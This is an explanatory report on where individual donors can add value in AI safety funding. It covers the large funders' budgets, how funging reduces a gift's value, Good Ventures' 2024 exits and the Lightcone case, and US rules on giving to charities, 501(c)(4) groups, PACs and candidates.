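# Where individual donors have an advantage over large AI safety funders

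## Who pays for AI safety work, and when an individual's gift adds to it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It includes technical research on AI models, policy research and advocacy, and courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest is done by non-profits that have little to sell and depend on donations. Most of that money comes from a few very large funders.

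A foundation with a professional staff and hundreds of millions of dollars a year has presumably already paid for the best projects it knows about. Some people in the field still think an individual, whether giving $500 or $2 million, can do more good with a dollar than the foundation does with its last one, by paying for what the foundation cannot or will not fund: candidates for office, very small or early projects, urgent requests, and areas it has dropped. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who the large funders are and what they do when somebody else pays.

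### The large funders

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the largest source of money for AI safety work. It relies on advice from Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, that investigates projects and recommends grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money for those grants. Other donors use the same advice, but Open Philanthropy reported that they accounted for only about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

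Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that roughly $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking in 2026 would come from Good Ventures itself, with dozens of other funders adding to that.

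Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best running count of funding for the whole field. Manifund is an online platform where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses or targets, and some money appears in more than one row. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public grant lists, which is probably why it differs from Coefficient Giving's own figure.

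| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Gifts it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | $409M | $1B | From $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M | From $100,000 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | None sought |
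| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund run from the UK and Sweden | No figure | $100M | By arrangement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | No stated policy |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund for small grants | $1.2M | $4M | Any size |
| Six smaller funders and platforms | Manifund among them | $31M | $134M | Varies |

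On these numbers, Coefficient Giving moved about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and will move about 54 percent in 2026. Much of the drop comes from counting the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its grants in this area. Without it, the 2026 share is 62 percent. Benjamin Todd similarly estimated in early 2025, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that more than half of philanthropic money for the field came from Good Ventures.

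Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors compares them, and donors pay for the resulting grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $29 million as AI funding. The main 2026 round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of the fund's own estimate, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second donor. Manifund attributes $34.10 million of the recommendations to Tallinn and $29.03 million to Moskovitz. Moskovitz's money is also behind Good Ventures, so the fund is less independent of that money than it used to be.

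Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Its published total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so its $200 million target for the year looks well within reach. It also runs a private fund for people who give more than $100,000. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that this fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations.

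The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller than these, but it mattered to people starting out. It pooled donations from the public and made small grants, often to individuals. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, worth just under $35 million. The average was around $42,000, compared with about $1.8 million for the Coefficient Giving grants in the table. In August 2026 the managers stepped back and closed the fund, for reasons they give in *Closing the LTFF*. Its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and started with about $1 million. The new fund's grants will typically stay below $150,000.

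A donor with $5,000 who would rather let a professional choose therefore has fewer options than in 2024. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms that the fund has left that organisation's donation platform. The Transformative AI Fund takes gifts of any size, as do the regrantors on Manifund, who each receive a budget and make grants from it on their own judgement.

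### What funging does to a gift

Suppose a large funder plans its grant to a research group around what other people give. A donor gives the group $10,000, so the funder gives $8,000 less than it had intended and spends that $8,000 on the next project on its list. The group ends up only $2,000 better off, and the donor has in effect mostly supported a project they did not choose and may never hear of. Donors call this funging, from "fungible".

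Three quantities settle what the gift was worth. Let *v* be the good that a dollar does in the recipient's hands, *w* the good that a dollar does in the large funder's next-best grant, and *f* the share of the gift by which the large funder cuts its own. Then

value of a dollar given = (1 − *f*) × *v* + *f* × *w*

Let *w* be 1, so that value is measured relative to the large funder's next-best grant, and let the recipient's work be worth 1.5. In the example *f* is 0.8, so the dollar is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the funder does not react at all, *f* is 0 and the dollar is worth 1.5. If the funder cuts its grant by the whole amount, *f* is 1 and the dollar is worth 1, the same as if the donor had given it to the large funder.

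The same formula, rearranged, gives the donor's gain over the large funder's next-best grant as (1 − *f*) × (*v* − *w*). Both factors must be above zero, so an individual has an advantage only when there is a gap the large funder will not fill and the work in that gap is better than what the large funder would pay for next. The work should also be at least as good as anything else the donor could support. A gap may exist because the work is poor, but people who argue for giving in the gaps tend to focus on whether anyone else will fill them. If *v* is 0.7 and nobody else will pay, the donor's dollar is worth 0.7. With *f* at 0.8 it would have been worth 0.94, so in this case funging reduces the loss from a bad choice.

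In practice, *v* can be estimated from funding bars. The value of a funder's next-best grant is close to its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Todd, who had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that groups Good Ventures would not fund had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. He guessed that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. The example uses 1.5, the bottom of his range. The range is one person's estimate from one grant round, though he made it just after comparing that round's applications.

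Coefficient Giving claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that its staff could typically refer outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This claim warrants some caution because the post was written to recruit donors, it gives no calculation for the range, and the advice was for people giving at least $250,000 a year. But Coefficient Giving also advises Good Ventures, so it should know Good Ventures' marginal grants better than most.

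The same post describes cases in which *f* is negative. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Then *f* is −1, and the outside dollar in the running example is worth 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2. The 1 is subtracted because the extra Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have gone to the next-best grant. If the recipient's work is worth only 1, the result is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the match adds nothing.

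Some funders match gifts explicitly. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes pledges, introduced in 2025, under which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors match outside gifts to a recipient at a set rate up to a ceiling. These pledges make *f* negative only if the matching money would not have reached the recipient anyway. It would have if, for instance, other donors were certain to fill the match.

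Nobody publishes *f*, and a large funder may not know it either, because it would have to know what it would have given if the donor had kept their money. Open Philanthropy said it did not yet have clear principles for handling this risk, beyond telling donors about it and about the guardrails in specific cases. Small gifts carry the same risk. A grantmaker will not notice $500, but it will look at how much a group still has to raise, and that figure already reflects the small gifts. A donor can ask the recipient what its largest funder would do if the money came from elsewhere, and treat the answer as a guess.

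### Levin's four kinds of gap

In December 2024 Trevor Levin, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, argued against the idea that individuals' gifts merely replace money that major donors would otherwise give. He wrote in a personal capacity and said that several senior colleagues had argued with him about it. He named four cases in which individuals, including small donors, could still add something: work that a major funder's money would harm, work that a major funder cannot find or assess in time, gifts whose size is limited by law, and areas that major funders have chosen to leave.

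A large funder's money can do harm when a group's influence depends on who pays for it. Coefficient Giving gives two examples: a conservative think tank is more persuasive to conservatives if its donors are recognisably conservative, and a group that works on European policy does better with European money. Independence is also valuable in itself to an organisation that would otherwise get most of its budget from one source. In the formula, *v* then depends on whose dollar it is. Good Ventures could pay for the work, but the work would be worth less if it did, so it has a reason to hold back or to wait until others have paid their part.

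Large funders miss some grants and make others late because their staff have limited time. A grantmaker whose usual grant runs to seven figures will not hear of every person who needs $20,000 to leave a job, or of every event that needs money by the end of the month. Levin thought people who work in AI safety were especially well placed to fill these gaps, because they meet such projects through colleagues and can judge them. He said he was saving for a five-figure gift of his own for this reason. Whether *f* is zero here depends on what would have happened later. If the large funder would have found the project six months later, the individual's gift has added six months of work, which may be a lot or very little.

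Legal caps are the clearest case. US law limits what any one person may give directly to a candidate's campaign, and the limit for a billionaire is the same as for a schoolteacher. Moskovitz cannot use up anyone else's allowance, and his foundation cannot give to campaigns at all. The legal forms that matter are these:

- A 501(c)(3) is a US charity that takes tax-deductible gifts, may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns.
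- A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit and do some election work, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it.
- A PAC, or political action committee, raises money to spend on elections; the type known as a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but may not give to a campaign or coordinate its spending with one.

The caps apply to campaigns and ordinary PACs. A rich donor can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4), so an individual's gift there can still replace money the rich donor would have given.

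Areas that a major funder has left, as Good Ventures left several in 2024, seem to have an *f* of zero by definition, but their *v* may be low. A funder may drop an area because it judges the work to be weak, and an individual who then steps in is betting against the judgement of its full-time staff. It may also drop an area for reasons that have little to do with results per dollar, such as reputation or the time its principals can spare. Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, has said that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue. A donor who funds one of these has the support of the adviser's judgement.

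## Paying for work that Good Ventures has left or is ill placed to fund

Suppose an area of research has five projects, worth 3, 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 per dollar on a scale where the large funder's bar is 1. The funder pays for the first four, which leaves only the fifth for a small donor who likes the area. Then the funder leaves for reasons unrelated to the projects' quality. A donor can now fund the project worth 3 without being smarter than the foundation's staff or knowing of anything they missed. If other donors have already covered the best two, the next gift can still go to the project worth 1.5.

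That is the strongest version of the case for filling a dominant funder's gaps, and it depends heavily on why the funder left. If the funder had correctly concluded that all five projects were worth half as much, the same gift buys 0.75. Good Ventures' 2024 exits are a useful test because Moskovitz and his critics argued publicly and at length about his reasons.

### The exits of June 2024

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme, but by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made this decision, explaining that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". It added that the choice did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that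 it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would take on some of them.

A foundation has good reason to be kind about grantees it is dropping, so this is weak evidence on its own. Alexander Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited attention, so he expected the marginal opportunities left to other funders to look better. He named research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one area Good Ventures would not fund. Open Philanthropy's staff had only been interested in exploring this area, so Good Ventures declined to enter it rather than withdrew from it, and the 5 percent probably leaves it out.

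Neither organisation published a full list. Several readers asked for one so that donors would know which gaps to fill. Moskovitz refused, saying that more detail would give people more to attack. He explained that he meant attacks from within effective altruism, a movement that provides much AI safety funding, because people there "want to debate the borders".

For the AI-related areas, the record therefore comes mostly from people who saw grants stop. Todd published the fullest list in January 2025, using his own categories. Many of the names on it belong to the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, which took up AI risk early. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the community's main forum, LessWrong, and a conference venue in Berkeley called Lighthaven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was among the first organisations to study AI risk.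 The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is known for its workshops, and SPARC is a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers.

| Area | Examples | What the funder or its adviser confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Post-alignment" questions | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive growth | Digital minds, in June 2024 |
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy |
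| Rationality community | LessWrong, Lightcone, SPARC, CFAR, MIRI | The community in general, without a list of groups |
| High school outreach | Non-Trivial | Not in either announcement |

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or was only partly funding, for other reasons. Some technical safety non-profits were probably short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess them. Open Philanthropy had judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to be an agent, to be below its bar for funding, so the argument from the five projects does not apply to that work.

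In a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that it had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience because of the decision on digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative. It had raised some money elsewhere but had no long-term commitments.

The exclusion of right-of-centre groups is harder to establish. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". One commenter replied only, "This is false." Others cited grants for the Niskanen Center's work on immigration, a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union and a Norwegian think tank that works with conservative lawmakers. None of these grants is very relevant to US AI policy after the change. Habryka then had a language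 model sort Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and said he knew of no public counterexample. He was also unimpressed by the model's results when he asked for left-leaning grants, so the exercise is weak evidence.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the exclusion had fuzzy boundaries but was much narrower than Habryka had described, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. In October 2025 Good Ventures reopened to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, which confirms that it had been restricting both.

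### Habryka's and Moskovitz's accounts of the exits

Habryka thinks Good Ventures left this work because of concerns about reputation. In a podcast interview, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said Moskovitz became more worried about how his giving looked in mid-2023 or early 2024. By his account, a project's reputational risk then had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

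Habryka had also complained, in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, that Lightcone could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety. Good Ventures had described its decision as a retreat from certain topics, but AI safety was a topic it was keeping. Habryka concluded that the foundation was excluding people for their methods, their associations and the conclusions they might reach, and called the policy a "blacklist". He wanted Good Ventures to judge each group on its effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so.

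Habryka has a stake in this because his organisation lost funding, and he also believes that the combined giving of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy does more harm than good. But he is one of the few grantees who have publicly described the exit, and Moskovitz largely agreed with him on the point about associations.

Moskovitz wrote that he could not know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust by default. He first tried to remove individual problems, but this failed because he could not tell when making a grant whether he would later regret it, so he made broad cuts instead. He did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement on this either. His reasons for wanting any cuts remain in dispute.

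He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a term. Money was no longer his scarcest resource, and each new area used up energy, attention and political influence and added stress. Whether he would accept those burdens depended on how convinced he was that the work was worth it. He feared retribution for his national political work but was convinced it was worth it. He had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, but had never become convinced, so defending it felt like a much greater burden. He wrote that he had concentrated the cuts in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was highest.

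Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money led to, and doubted that he could delegate that responsibility. He had once proposed endowing an independent regrantor so that somebody else would own the decisions, but Open Philanthropy's staff told him that critics would hold him to account anyway. People in San Francisco had blamed him when a group his foundation funded in 2019 went on to support Chesa Boudin, who became the city's district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and the grant was for unrelated work.

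Moskovitz's and Habryka's accounts overlap more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Moskovitz at first accepted much of Habryka's guess that reputation and "weird" associations mattered, then took the comment back because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. Both men wanted more donors in the field. Moskovitz hoped others would fund the work he was leaving, and wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (positive expected value).

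On Habryka's account, Good Ventures' exit should hardly lower a donor's estimate of the work. On Moskovitz's account, it should lower the estimate somewhat, because he had seen outcomes he disliked and had been slow to be convinced, but only somewhat, because he was not ranking projects by results per dollar. Halving the estimate, as in the pessimistic version of the five projects, seems too much for the areas as a whole.

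It could easily be right for a particular group, though. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose work it valued about what had helped them get there, and weighted their answers by how important it thought their work was. Habryka later published some of the resulting costs per point of impact: $9 for SPARC, $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum, and $273 for CFAR. SPARC, LessWrong and CFAR are all on Todd's list, so the exclusions included the two cheapest of these five and the most expensive. The survey is old, it was only one input to Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, and the SPARC figure ignores the cost of volunteers' time. Still, the results are a good reason to judge the dropped groups one at a time.

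### What a higher bar implies for $10,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in the round that Todd helped assess in late 2024. They allocated more than $19 million, partly because so much good work was short of money, but funding gaps remained.

Todd estimates that the groups Good Ventures would not fund have access to about a quarter of philanthropic money and face a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. These two estimates look compatible on a rough check. If every doubling of an area's money adds the same amount of good, then cutting the money to a quarter makes the last dollar worth four times as much. Todd's range is lower than that, as we would expect if the remaining donors steer their money towards groups that can't get funding elsewhere.

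Taken at face value, a $10,000 gift to one of these groups does as much good as $15,000 to $30,000 of Good Ventures' next-best grants. This assumes a good deal:

- The gift goes to a project close to the higher bar. Exclusion by Good Ventures does not raise the value of a project that the round's assessors had ranked far below the line. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a list of groups that would have received more if it had allocated another $5 million or $10 million, which is a reasonable place to look, although Todd warned that the assessors had put less effort into that part.
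- The assessors were right about the work. If Moskovitz's doubts mean that they overrated it, and its true value is a third lower, the range becomes $10,000 to $20,000 and at the bottom the advantage has gone.
- The donor values the same things as the assessors. Someone who puts no weight on the moral status of digital minds gains nothing from a gap there.
- The estimate still holds. It describes a moment when money outside Good Ventures was much scarcer than it later became.

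Most of this advantage survives funging, because any donors who give less in response are donors other than Good Ventures. Suppose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors respond to the $10,000 by giving the group $5,000 less. They then spend that $5,000 on their own next-best project, which also has to clear the higher bar.

### Lightcone's finances after the exit

Lightcone is the best-documented of the dropped organisations, and its history is a little more complicated than either account of the exits. Open Philanthropy once recommended $4.5 million to it over two years, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure general support*. In 2023 it recommended $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*. Average annual funding therefore fell from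 $2.25 million to $1.48 million, and Open Philanthropy decided on this reduction before the June 2024 announcement.

Part of Lightcone's loss therefore looks like an ordinary judgement by grantmakers. Habryka recalled that Open Philanthropy's staff thought little of Lightspeed Grants, a programme he was building so that more donors could distribute money. He said that after six months of delay they told him they would fund only LessWrong. He did not think the decision was crazy, since Jaan Tallinn was better placed to pay. A donor who replaced that money would have been disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's staff as well as with Moskovitz.

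The later loss of support for LessWrong is a better example of the funding gap donors hope to find. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, still described LessWrong as strongly positive for the field's growth. According to Habryka, the staff who assessed Lightcone thought it was probably still highly cost-effective but could not recommend funding it because of their funders' constraints.

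Lightcone turned to the public, asking for $3 million for 2025. Its main appeal raised somewhat more than $2 million, and it had expected to close or make very deep cuts if it raised less than roughly that amount. Over all of 2025 it spent about $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations almost exactly covered the gap. About $1.7 million of this went to LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 covered Lighthaven's running deficit, and the remaining $1 million paid interest on Lighthaven's mortgage that had been deferred from the year before.

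Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected it to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* stood at $1,457,155 in June 2026, just above that minimum, though this total may leave out gifts made by other routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also promised to add 12.5 percent to donations, up to $325,000.

Before the fundraising total is known, a gift to Lightcone buys roughly its proportional share of a year of the organisation's work, even though Lightcone needs $1.4 million to survive. Suppose the total is equally likely to land anywhere between $1 million and $3 million. A $10,000 gift then has a 0.5 percent chance of being the one that takes the total past $1.4 million, and $10,000 is also 0.5 percent of a $2 million budget. The donor should therefore ask what Lightcone's work is worth on average. Once Lightcone's survival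 is secure, the donor should ask what it would do with more money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gave $3,000 in an earlier appeal, thought that giving beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid substantial downsizing was probably worse than some other options.

Estimates of the average value vary a lot. In April 2025 Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project. People viewed it more than nine million times. Habryka credited Lightcone with about 30 percent of its impact, while the AI Futures Project's estimates were closer to 15 percent. He also wrote that it was not obvious that the attention had done good, though he guessed it had.

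Mikhail Samin advised people not to donate to Lightcone. He argued that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends, and that Lightcone had used its resources in ways some donors came to regret. One of his examples was an event at Lighthaven with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a speaker. A donor who values only LessWrong is also paying for other things.

Lightcone survived, so other people filled this gap, though it took a public appeal each year. This supports the claim that individuals can replace a large funder at this scale, but it is weaker evidence for groups that have no well-known forum on which to ask for money.

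### Recipients that do better with somebody else's money

Some groups would not want Good Ventures' money, or not much of it, even if they could have it. Todd thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He suggested that donors look for groups in their own country, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain or CeSIA in France. China has openings that only Chinese citizens can fund.

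Only local donors have this advantage. A French engineer who gives €5,000 to a French think tank provides local funding, which Good Ventures cannot. An American who gives the same amount may attract less notice than an American foundation would, but the think tank would still be taking American money. The French donor also doesn't need to judge the quality of the work better than Good Ventures does, since Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that local funders were often more appropriate.

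According to Habryka, METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, and the Alignment Research Center, a related research group, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser noted that some organisations prefer funders without Good Ventures' or Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to particular grantees and AI companies. An evaluator's findings are useful only if people believe them, and readers who distrust the funder have a reason to discount even good testing.

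Individual donors can have conflicts of interest too. One reader of Todd's post replied that it had persuaded them to sell another $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly. Such a donor could help most of the groups on Todd's list, but an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models would have to think hard about whether to accept the gift, especially if the donor still held shares.

Scale is another limit. Todd wrote that METR had enough money for the short term but that its computing budget was growing very quickly, and donors giving $500 each are unlikely to keep up with that, even in large numbers. Donors who give hundreds of thousands of dollars could make a real difference to an evaluator's independence. They would also indirectly help groups that Good Ventures would not fund on any terms. Habryka complained that METR and the Alignment Research Center had absorbed a very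 large share of the money outside Open Philanthropy, which left less for those groups.

### The risk to everybody else's reputation

When a field has one main funder, that funder can refuse to pay for things that would embarrass everyone in it. A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* worried that this check is lost when funding is spread across more donors, because other funders may care less about the field's reputation. The commenter pointed to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave money away very quickly before it collapsed in 2022, and thought that some of what they funded had made other people in the movement look bad. Journalists also kept describing Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

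The number of donors makes this worse. If twenty people judge a risky project separately, it gets funded as soon as the most optimistic one agrees, and that person has quite likely underestimated the risk. The donor should subtract the harm to others from the value of the gift. If the work is worth 1.5 per dollar and Good Ventures' next-best grant is worth 1, the advantage disappears once each dollar does 0.5 worth of harm to others.

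It is unclear whether the dropped areas do that much damage. Another commenter observed that nearly all the bad press of the previous year had concerned work that Good Ventures was keeping. This is some evidence against a large effect, though the dropped areas were small and may not have attracted reporters yet. Habryka and Moskovitz gave only their impressions of how the unconventional work affected other donors. Habryka argued that it had brought in donors such as Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, so cutting it would cost the field money. Moskovitz found that hard to believe and thought the movement had been becoming less attractive to other funders.

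The risk also differs greatly between gifts. A think tank in Paris that takes French money creates very little, while an event with provocative speakers can create a lot. A commenter from Manifest, a forecasting conference, speculated that its choice of speakers was one reason Open Philanthropy had kept away from it and its sister organisations. A donor should find out what a group has done that might have put Good Ventures off, rather than assume that the foundation was merely squeamish. This is hard because Good Ventures never published the hazards it saw in each area, so a donor who replaces it will know less about them than it did.

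Moskovitz answered that spreading work across funders reduces some of the risks some of the time. On digital minds, he hoped for a new funder who would also take on the intellectual work and public communication. A donor giving a few million dollars could do that, but one giving $5,000 cannot and leaves the grantee to defend the work.

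## Giving to candidates and lobbying groups

A donor who funds work that Good Ventures dropped has to wonder whether the foundation was right to drop it. Gifts to political candidates mostly avoid this problem. The law bars foundations from giving to any candidate, so the lack of foundation money is not evidence that a candidate is weak.

Giving to candidates is probably the strongest case for an individual donor advantage in AI safety. Supporters often extend the argument to groups that lobby for AI laws, which foundations find awkward to fund. The argument is weaker there because the caps on gifts to candidates don't apply to those groups.

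### What the law allows

Good Ventures is a private foundation, a charity funded by one or a few sources. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes such a foundation on anything it spends to influence legislation or, with narrow exceptions, the outcome of a particular election. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists most grants to organisations that aren't charities, such as 501(c)(4) groups. A foundation can avoid the tax on those grants by accepting "expenditure responsibility", but the grants still can't be for lobbying. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must then make all reasonable efforts to see that the group spends the money only on the agreed purpose, get full reports from the group, and report in detail to the IRS.

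Foundation money can support lobbying indirectly, though. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation generally owes no tax on a general grant to a public charity that lobbies, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants* rules, a foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, if its grants don't exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. If a charity budgets $100,000 of a $500,000 project for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $400,000, and the remaining $100,000 must come from another source, such as an individual donor.

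The charity's own lobbying is also limited. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes an optional test that lets a 501(c)(3) put 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends each year into lobbying, and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may put $250,000 into lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may put in only $1 million, or 2 percent. The IRS taxes any excess at 25 percent.

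Less than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen this test, according to a 2012 estimate cited by Chung (2025) in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for the US Congress. The others must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their activities, a limit that has no fixed number. But the tax code defines lobbying fairly narrowly, as Chung also shows. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with government agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can publish a study of AI regulation, or talk to officials about how to enforce an existing rule, without using up any of its lobbying allowance.

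A 501(c)(4) group has no such limit on lobbying. It can also do campaign work if that isn't its main activity, but it may owe tax on its campaign spending. The table compares where an individual might give, with the federal limits for 2025-26.

| Recipient | Tax-deductible | Limit on an individual's gift | Donor's name public | Open to private foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | None | Generally not | Yes, but not for lobbying |
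| 501(c)(4) group | No | None | Generally not | With expenditure responsibility, but not for lobbying or elections |
| Ordinary PAC | No | $5,000 a year | Yes | No |
| Super PAC | No | None | Yes | No |
| Candidate for federal office | No | $3,500 per election | Yes | No |

### Why many modest donors matter to a campaign

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the campaign finance rules for congressional and presidential elections. Its limit on donations to a candidate applies separately to the primary and the general election, so an individual could give a candidate $7,000 in the 2025-26 cycle (FEC, *Contribution limits*). That cycle ended on 3 November 2026 (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new figure should come in early 2027. States set their own limits for state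 offices.

A campaign needs at least 143 donors to raise $1 million in hard money at these limits. If Moskovitz gives his $7,000, it still needs at least 142 others. He can't make up the rest by paying friends to give, because the rules in the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* ban gifts in another person's name. They also bar companies, unions, incorporated charities and federal contractors from giving to a campaign from their own funds.

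A large funder can't cut a gift that it was never allowed to make, so its response to a $7,000 gift is zero in the funging formula. But small donors may notice that a candidate has plenty of money and support somebody else, and a super PAC may decide that the candidate no longer needs its help. These effects are probably much smaller than the funging a donor should expect at a research group with one dominant funder.

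Hard money may also do more per dollar than money that outside groups spend. The campaign controls it, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs. Broadcasters must also offer candidates their lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, has estimated that the available gifts to politicians and PACs have about five times the impact of gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. His estimate doesn't separate candidates from PACs, and he gave no calculation for it, so it's best treated as an informed impression.

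Under the cap, donors can also give more if they give early. A donor who gives $7,000 before the primary can assign half to each election, and a candidate who wins the primary may carry over any leftover primary money. A donor who waits until after the primary can usually give only $3,500. The general-election half of an early gift carries little risk, because if the candidate loses the primary, the campaign must refund or properly reassign that money within 60 days.

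This was the reasoning behind appeals to donate to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, state legislators with a record on AI safety bills who ran for Congress in 2026. A donor still has to judge whether the gift is worth making, which depends on how close the race is and how much the candidate would do about AI in a legislature with 534 other members.

### Public records and government jobs

Gifts to candidates and PACs go into public records that anyone can search by name, so an official hiring for the next administration can see who supported the other party. This matters to some people who work on AI safety, because they want government jobs where they might do more good than their money would.

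*Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) tries to estimate how much political donations harm a donor's career, based on conversations with experts and people who had been through the process. The harm depends heavily on the job. The White House closely screens its roughly 4,000 political appointees for loyalty, and the author had heard a story of someone being kept out of a fairly important post by a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Screening the civil service's roughly 2.4 million people by their donations is illegal, but the author estimates that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20 percent harder to become a civil servant under the Trump administration. Donation history seems to matter little for technical jobs below leadership level.

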